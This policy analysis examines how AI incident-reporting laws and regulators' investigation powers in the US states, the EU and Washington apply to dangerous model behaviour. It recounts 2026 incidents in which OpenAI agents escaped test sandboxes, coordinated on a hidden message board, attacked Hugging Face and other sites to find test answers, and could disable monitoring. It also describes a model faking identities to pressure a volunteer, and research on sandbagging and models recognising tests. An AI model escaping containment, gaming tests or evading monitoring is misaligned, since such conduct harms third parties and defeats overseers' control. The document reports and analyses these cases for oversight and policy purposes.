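Finally, suppose a model breaks out of the closed system where its developer is testing it and reaches the internet. It enters another company's servers, and the developer shuts it down before anyone is injured.

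Under the state laws, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, though most people would use the term for this incident as well. Damage to the other company's servers would count only if it exceeded $1 billion.

The remaining ground for reporting is deception. A model that found a flaw in the test environment and used it to get out has not obviously deceived anyone. If it also falsified its logs so that staff would not notice, the case for reporting is much stronger. The developer might answer that this happened in an evaluation, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". A test of hacking skill is not designed to find out whether a model will deceive its developer, so the exception arguably doesn't apply. The developer could still say that the episode did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

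The company judges each of these points first, and the state may never learn that the question arose. SB 53 protects reasonable, good-faith mistakes in a company's public statements, but it has no similar protection for a company that wrongly decides not to report an incident. This may encourage cautious lawyers to report doubtful cases, though only modestly, since the maximum fine is $1 million.

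This case closely resembles OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

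In Europe, a developer would probably have to report the attack on another company's servers within five days if the breach was serious. It would probably also have five days to report an escape in which the model copied its own weights to an outside machine. It might not have to report a model that reached the internet but did nothing harmful there. It is also somewhat unclear whether the requirement applies to models that the developer has not yet put on the European market, although the Code is meant to cover a model's whole life.

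| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test shows help with a biological weapon | No incident report. Large developers publish a summary if they release the model, and may have to include it in a confidential summary if they use it internally | No incident report. Signatories of the Code describe the risk to the AI Office when they release the model |
| Customer uses the model for hacking | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic and the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Report if the attack caused a serious breach or other serious harm |
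| Model leaves its test environment, nobody injured | No report, unless it deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk, or caused catastrophic damage | Probably a report if it attacked other systems or copied out its weights |

### Who gets to read the reports

The state laws exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests, which fits Ding's argument for confidential channels. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports on internal use to staff who need to know. But officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

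None of the laws requires officials to warn the companies or people at risk. California's office must review the incident reports it receives from developers, and the attorney general can sue over violations. If a report described a flaw in software that many water plants use, the office could probably find a way to alert them, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

The office is better known for managing wildfires and earthquakes than for judging AI tests. It is acquiring some expertise, though. Singer and colleagues disclose that Michael Chen, who helped write their Carnegie study, now works there. Their study lists how to triage incident information among the choices California must make early on. Because the reporting triggers are so narrow, the office may have more trouble getting enough reports than sorting through too many.

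New York and Illinois will require each large developer to file a statement listing its contact details and its owners' names, and to pay a share of the agency's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The statements don't describe what a model can do, but they give officials a list of large developers and a way to contact them.

### Older duties that cover AI in part

Companies also have disclosure duties that legislators and regulators wrote to address other problems. Merken and Scarcella describe the main American ones. A public company must disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely business effect of a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors.

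This securities rule is meant to inform investors, so it doesn't apply to a company whose shares are not publicly traded. It also covers only incidents affecting the company's own information systems. When a model breaks into somebody else's servers, the victim may therefore have to report the incident while the developer does not. The four days start only after the company decides that the incident is material, although it must not delay that decision unreasonably.

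All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require notice to regulators. If a customer used a model to steal a hospital's patient records, the hospital would have to tell the patients. If the customer stole industrial designs instead, these laws would generally not apply.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, such as by hiding known security weaknesses or making false claims about its safeguards. This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they promise, but it could also encourage them to promise less.

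### Promises and bills in Washington

In late September 2026, AI companies signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary and does not itself create a fine for failing to disclose information. It would be legally enforceable mainly through the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deception, if a company falsely told the public that it was keeping its promises.

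In July 2023 several leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 of these companies against a detailed rubric, using only what each company had disclosed publicly. The average score was little more than half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

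A low score may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the weights result probably understates how well they protect them. But an safeguard that nobody can confirm is little better than a missing one for a regulator that relies on disclosure.

Some senators want binding rules. According to Gold, two Democrats, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, are behind the disclosure bill of 24 September, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Merken and Scarcella mention another federal bill, which its sponsor calls a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. That duty would apply to the escaped model even if nobody was injured.

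The four senators' bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

A federal reporting rule could also change what the states receive. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of its own, and developers that followed the federal rule would then not have to report to California. New York would still require a copy of every report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also matched the state's requirements on catastrophic-risk assessment and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. There is currently no general federal incident-reporting system.

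### How fully developers comply

Nobody outside government can yet count the reports developers have made under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

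California's summary will contain anonymised totals for the incidents the office has reviewed. So few companies train frontier models that anonymity may be hard to preserve, and officials might leave out details to protect it. The totals will also be a poor measure of compliance, because they cannot include anything that developers concealed. Even a total of zero would not show that developers had broken the law, since they may not have had to report the best-known AI incident of 2026.

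## Official powers to investigate, and what an examiner can learn about a model

An annual count of reports cannot include what developers concealed, so an authority has to investigate to find it. The European Union has given its officials the fullest powers to investigate, which they have been able to use since 2 August 2026. American officials can demand documents under laws that predate the technology. But in both the United States and Britain, official testing of models still depends mostly on the developer's consent.

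### From a letter to a recall

In Europe, these powers belong to the Commission, which works mainly through its AI Office. Officials start with a written request, in which they may ask a company for the technical documents that the AI Act already makes it keep and anything else they need to judge whether it is obeying the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The company's lawyers may write the answer, but the company remains responsible for it.

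A general duty to report leaves the developer room to argue about which results are "dangerous". If an official instead asks for every biological-weapons test since January, the developer has much less to interpret and can be fined for leaving one out. However, officials in Brussels have to think to ask for those tests.

Officials can also evaluate the model themselves, after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. Officials may evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the Act, but only if the information they requested was insufficient. They may also evaluate it to investigate a systemic risk, and that condition doesn't apply. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists would be an obvious reason to start such an investigation.

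The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, explains how much access officials can demand. This access can include the source code, the model weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Officials can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. They can also make the developer switch off its logging, because a developer that watched the tests could learn what officials were looking for and train its next model to pass.

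If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A company may offer its own remedy during talks, and the Commission can then make that promise binding. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act. Since Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks, failing to address a danger could be such evidence.

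A company that refuses information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million for each of these violations, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The fine applies only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

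These articles do not let officials search an office or question staff under oath, whereas EU competition inspectors can arrive at a company unannounced. The AI Office therefore depends on the developer to connect it to the right model and hand over the complete file. A developer willing to risk the fine could supply a slightly different version of the model, and officials might have trouble noticing.

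So far, the AI Office is publicly known to have used only its least intrusive power, requesting information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have their documents ready.

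The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies can complain if they think the model's developer has broken the Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A company that uses a model every day may notice a problem that an official would not, though it will rarely see anything the developer has not released.

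The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Subpoenas and export controls in the United States

American investigators rely mainly on general laws. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, written answers and testimony when investigating unfair or deceptive business practices. It can also order companies to file reports without suspecting them of wrongdoing, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer AI chatbots as companions. State attorneys general have similar powers under consumer protection law, prosecutors can use grand juries, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas.

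An agency can investigate without a victim. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. But there has to be a law that the agency enforces. Discovering a hazardous capability does not break any law, so an investigator would need another reason to ask, such as a public statement that the model was safe. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives its attorney general such a reason. Even then, a subpoena mostly produces existing records and testimony from memory, so it is a poor way to get a company to run a new test.

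The executive order of June 2026 gives federal officials access to a model up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, describes the result as licensing in practice.

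The official in the water-plant example knew about a danger but could not stop the release. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could stop a release, but how it decides when to do so is much less clear. In early November the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework, according to The Information. A developer invited to submit a model therefore has to guess which results would lead officials to block it. Some developers may cooperate to avoid a surprise, while others may show officials as little as possible. The order alone gives officials no way to penalise them for doing so.

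The duty-of-care draft that senators were discussing in September could require a developer to prove to the commerce secretary that it was taking reasonable steps. Officials would not have to find the danger first, which would help an agency with few examiners, but they would have to decide what is reasonable. Courts often judge this in negligence cases by what other careful businesses do. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they could all be making the same dangerous omission.

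### Testing by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to access a developer's model, and its test of Claude Mythos Preview depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise tests models under agreements with companies.

If a developer consents to an examination, the two sides can start without a legal dispute, and the developer's engineers may explain things that its lawyers would have left out. But the developer can stop cooperating, perhaps after an embarrassing result.

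Official tests can also cause incidents. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) links to its report of a test by a British institute in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. The volunteer was a real person who maintained software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Examiners who connect a model to the internet make the test more realistic, but they also take on some of the responsibility for containing the model.

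| Power | Can the authority compel it? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU information request | Yes, with fines | Documents and written answers |
| EU evaluation | Yes, with fines | The model, with up to the access employees have |
| American subpoenas and similar demands | Yes, through the courts | Records and testimony relevant to a law the authority enforces |
| June 2026 executive order | No | The model, up to 30 days before release |
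| US export controls | Yes | Power to restrict supply of a model |
| Senate draft on duty of care | It would be able to | Proof of reasonable steps |
| British and American testing institutes | No | Models that developers agree to supply |

### Querying, opening up and reading the files

An examiner can send a model tasks and judge its replies, study the model's internal workings, or read the developer's records. Each method can reveal things the others miss.

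Querying is best at proving that a model can do something, such as break into a test network. A failure is weaker evidence, because the examiner may have given the model poor instructions or too few attempts. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days to query Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, but ran only a few tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for interview. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

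Queries reveal more if the examiner can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Through the review, METR found many cases of cheating. The review also helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether anything could make the results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but it had to take OpenAI's word for some of them.

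An examiner who has a model's weights can measure activity inside the model or retrain it to see whether hidden abilities appear. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, then gave four teams up to three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment was very small, and it doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did. Still, it supports the EU's decision to ask for more than query access.

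*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the test proposed earlier, in which examiners receive a model whose makers have concealed an ability. The researchers, some of them from the British institute, worked in two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on purpose. The other could not reliably tell which models were hiding an ability. Querying failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Retraining worked better, because a single correct example of the task was enough to bring back a hidden ability. But it also raised the scores of some models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove concealment.

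A developer accused on that evidence would have a good defence. An official might do better to leave the question of blame open and treat the model's score after retraining as its real ability. That score is also more useful for deciding whether a release is safe.

Records can establish blame because they show which tests the company ran, who saw the results and what those people decided. An examiner cannot learn any of this from the model. Records are also the only good source on misuse, because a model's weights do not record which customers used it for fraud. After an incident, logs can show how the system behaved and when staff noticed. But records contain only what somebody wrote down and kept, and a company that expects an investigation may write down less.

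### Models that recognise a test

All testing relies on a model behaving in much the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 collections, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to say which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well have overtaken people.

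Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models often behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 to stop secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that this might be a test. Making a model more aware of being tested reduced its secret rule-breaking, and making it less aware increased it, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

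This problem is worse for questions about what a model tends to do than about what it can do. Completing a difficult attack demonstrates the skill even if the model recognized the test. But a model that didn't deceive its developer in a test may have held back because it recognized the test, and in that case the examiner would probably judge it safer than it is.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an emissions test, so finding the software was strong evidence of fraud. A language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anybody intending it. An examiner who discovers this has learned that the test results are unreliable but has not found wrongdoing by the developer.

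Access to a model's internals partly addresses the problem of models recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. An examiner who could only query the model could not run this experiment. The EU's rules allow it, since they cover access to "inspect and modify the system state". An examiner can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use inside the company, where it is less likely to recognise a situation as a test.

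### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what a skilled examiner can learn with a developer's cooperation. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI models. If each model helps build the next, officials may have less time to notice a hazardous capability before a stronger model replaces the one they are studying.

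From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny, the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR did not test the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, and relied on records and interviews instead.

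METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation used a single score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which it described as a subjective judgement. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

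An outsider could have worked out some of this from published benchmarks, but the records added two things an outsider could not have known. One was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, including models the company never released. Staff can use an unreleased model for months to help build its successor, while the public record covers only earlier models.

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

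The public statement accurately described the company's best estimate, so a law against false statements would probably not have applied to it. But a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already.

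METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

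Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Ding's model of safety warnings gives this argument some support, since a rival that learns how a competitor got ahead may hurry to catch up. But the argument also suits a company that would rather not publish its weaknesses, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a given redaction.

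Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the assessment to mean that, on a simple projection, AI systems that fully improve themselves are less than a year away. He stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions included the details of the bottlenecks.

Anthropic's decision to drop a planned check midway through the work may matter more to a regulator than the redactions. The check concerned how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it. A voluntary evaluator can report that a company has withdrawn a question, as METR did, but can't insist on an answer. The AI Office could threaten a fine if the information were necessary to judge compliance with the Act.

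METR disclosed pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. Still, in May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

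### Can an agency find the people?

The usual objection to official investigation is that agencies lack skill and staff. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Guha and colleagues' figures show that few new AI specialists join the American government, and even the EU has only 36 people to evaluate every general-purpose model on its market.

METR's work gives a rough idea of what the EU's 36 staff could do. Its assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. If the EU's staff each worked 45 weeks a year on nothing else, they could complete nearly 60 assessments of that size. If half of them had to deal with documents and lawyers instead, they could complete about 30, or three a year for each of ten developers. That would be useful scrutiny, but it assumes that developers are as cooperative as Anthropic mostly was and that staff are as experienced as METR's, which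 is likely to be harder to achieve than hiring enough people.

Agencies can hire outside expertise. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf and keep a list of approved experts. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler. But the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could exclude many of the best-qualified people, because the easiest way to learn how a frontier laboratory works is to work with one.

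They can also use third-party evaluators, organisations outside both the developer and the government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among those it works with. Anthropic believes evaluators need expertise and should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it for money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require redactions. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's work instead of relying on its reputation.

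An evaluator working for the Commission would have a stronger position than one working at the developer's invitation. The developer could not withdraw a question simply by changing its mind, and the Commission would see the full evidence even if the public did not. METR already gives technical assistance to the AI Office, but its unpaid agreements with Anthropic might prevent it from officially evaluating the company, depending on how strictly the Commission treats them.

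The easiest answer to the objection is to make the developer do the work. An official can tell it to run a particular test ten times and send the full transcripts, which takes the official an hour and the developer perhaps a week. The official would then repeat a few tests to see whether the results matched. METR's review of Mythos 5.1 similarly relied on Anthropic for all 212 benchmark scores.

Such checks are much more likely to catch widespread falsification than a single false score. If a developer had falsified 20 of 212 scores, repeating ten tests at random would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false score. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be less than 5%. The official should therefore repeat the tests for the worst dangers every time and choose only the rest at random. Someone has to know which tests matter most, so even a regulator that leaves nearly all the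 work to developers needs a few people who could have done it themselves.

Investigating misuse and incidents requires less of this rare expertise. A detective who has worked on computer crime can read access logs, compare them with a victim's records and ask an engineer why nobody closed an account. The shortage of specialists is most serious when officials investigate hazardous capabilities, because they may have nothing to examine except the model and the developer's description of it.

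## The OpenAI incidents of 2026 as a test of both regimes

OpenAI had several incidents with outside victims in 2026. Such incidents should be among the easiest dangers for an authority to discover. Both California and the federal government investigated, but almost everything the public knows about the incidents came from OpenAI or private outsiders.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, the trouble began on 12 May during a training run. An AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. Over the following weeks, the agents turned the server into a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet.

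A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But the managers who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Their repairs accidentally wiped the board, and the company restarted its tests of hacking skill. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and another route to the internet. From 10 July they attacked Hugging Face, searching for answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

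Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based monitoring. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which few other victims could have done.

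Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, its staff traced the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it announced that it was responsible on 21 July. OpenAI had also disclosed a separate escape on 20 July, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

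OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, which in most cases requires an injury or a catastrophe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when or in how much detail.

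If SB 53 had been wide enough to cover the break-in, its 15-day limit would have run from 20 July to 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed it publicly. A report on what the team saw in late May would have been far more useful, because it would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But nobody had been hurt by then, and OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications, so a duty to report "serious" events would probably not have covered what the team saw. A duty to report any unauthorised connection to the internet might have covered it, but would also have produced many reports of little interest.

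Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. OpenAI may not have broken any rules, because the EU's Code of Practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI published its post one day after tracing the attack. The AI Office also could not fine anyone until August. Benifei's complaint is therefore a stronger criticism of the deadline than of the company.

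### What OpenAI added and what others found

OpenAI released further details in stages. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. At a security conference on 5 August, it described the message board.

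The technical report followed on 26 August. It acknowledged that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On the same day, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested.

OpenAI limited what the two organisations could examine. Fortune reports that they could examine events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when the first warnings appeared. Mission Local adds that the organisations agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had investigated afterwards. A court would probably care more about those questions than about how the agents cooperated. OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for the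 limits, such as getting a report out quickly, and it did not answer Mission Local's request for comment.

Nine days later, on 4 September, Reuters reported that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it to exchange messages, an incident OpenAI had not mentioned (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Outside researchers had spotted the traces in August, and two people familiar with the matter supported their account. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

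OpenAI at first said it could not respond to research it had not seen, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). It confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story appeared (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Part of the researchers' evidence was that much of the activity came from Microsoft computers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards, according to the National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*. Some investigators inside the company reportedly wanted to look into the episode more closely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged them.

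By 9 September the researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, had found a dozen more websites where agents that were apparently OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, Fortune reported. The researchers had no legal powers and no access to the company, but they could find the agents because the agents had left messages on public pages. An escape confined to a developer's own servers would not leave such messages.

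Other developers also had such incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Meta made a similar admission. In July, KQED counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having disclosed a containment failure, but by mid-November Google and Meta had disclosed attacks too.

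This looks a little like the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, in which one firm's disclosure makes the others' silence suspicious. Or companies may have started looking for such incidents only after July, and so had nothing to disclose before.

### The investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal inquiry in early September. He already had unusual leverage over OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", so it may have had information in July that the public did not.

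At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena seeking information on the Hugging Face incident and other cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

A coalition of attorneys general from other states, including Pennsylvania's, also asked OpenAI for information. In its press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania office described the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI had "released" in July. OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. If OpenAI is right, the officials misunderstood a basic fact that matters legally, because many duties begin only at release.

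The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the risks that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers poses to consumers. A senior official told Reuters on 1 October that the inquiry was the first formal American enforcement action over rogue AI agents, according to IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters story. California had opened its own inquiry weeks earlier, so the claim makes more sense if he meant federal action.

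The commission issued subpoenas in October and was also interested in METR. An evaluator's files could be valuable to an investigator because they may contain material that a developer had the right to keep out of the published report. But developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and a company may show METR less if it expects the government to obtain whatever it shares.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November on two legal grounds. The first is public nuisance, on the theory that the company's conduct could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public at large (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The second is the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer protection statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and the BBC. Bonta also alleges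 that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Neither ground depends on SB 53's definition of an incident, so a state could sue over the hack under much older rules even if its AI law did not require a report about it.

California alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (Attorney General's Office, 2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky practices. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny. He called the hack one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", but the Guardian's report does not describe the other 79 or identify whose models were involved.

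OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. It also said most of the cases it had found were low severity. No court has ruled on the allegations. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI separately under California's computer crime law, and the company calls that suit completely without merit.

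### How each fact became public

The table lists the main facts and allegations in the order in which they came out.

| What the public learned | When | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July | The victim found it |
| An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped and posted to GitHub | 20 July | OpenAI volunteered it |
| OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | 21 July | OpenAI volunteered it |
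| The models had also used accounts on other services | 28 July | OpenAI volunteered it |
| The agents had shared a message board | 5 August | OpenAI volunteered it |
| OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May | 26 August | OpenAI volunteered it |
| Claude models had entered three companies' systems | After the July disclosures | Anthropic volunteered it |
| Agents had taken over a German website | 4 September | Outside researchers found it |
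| Agents had apparently acted on a dozen more websites | 9 September | Outside researchers found it |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Early October | OpenAI volunteered it |
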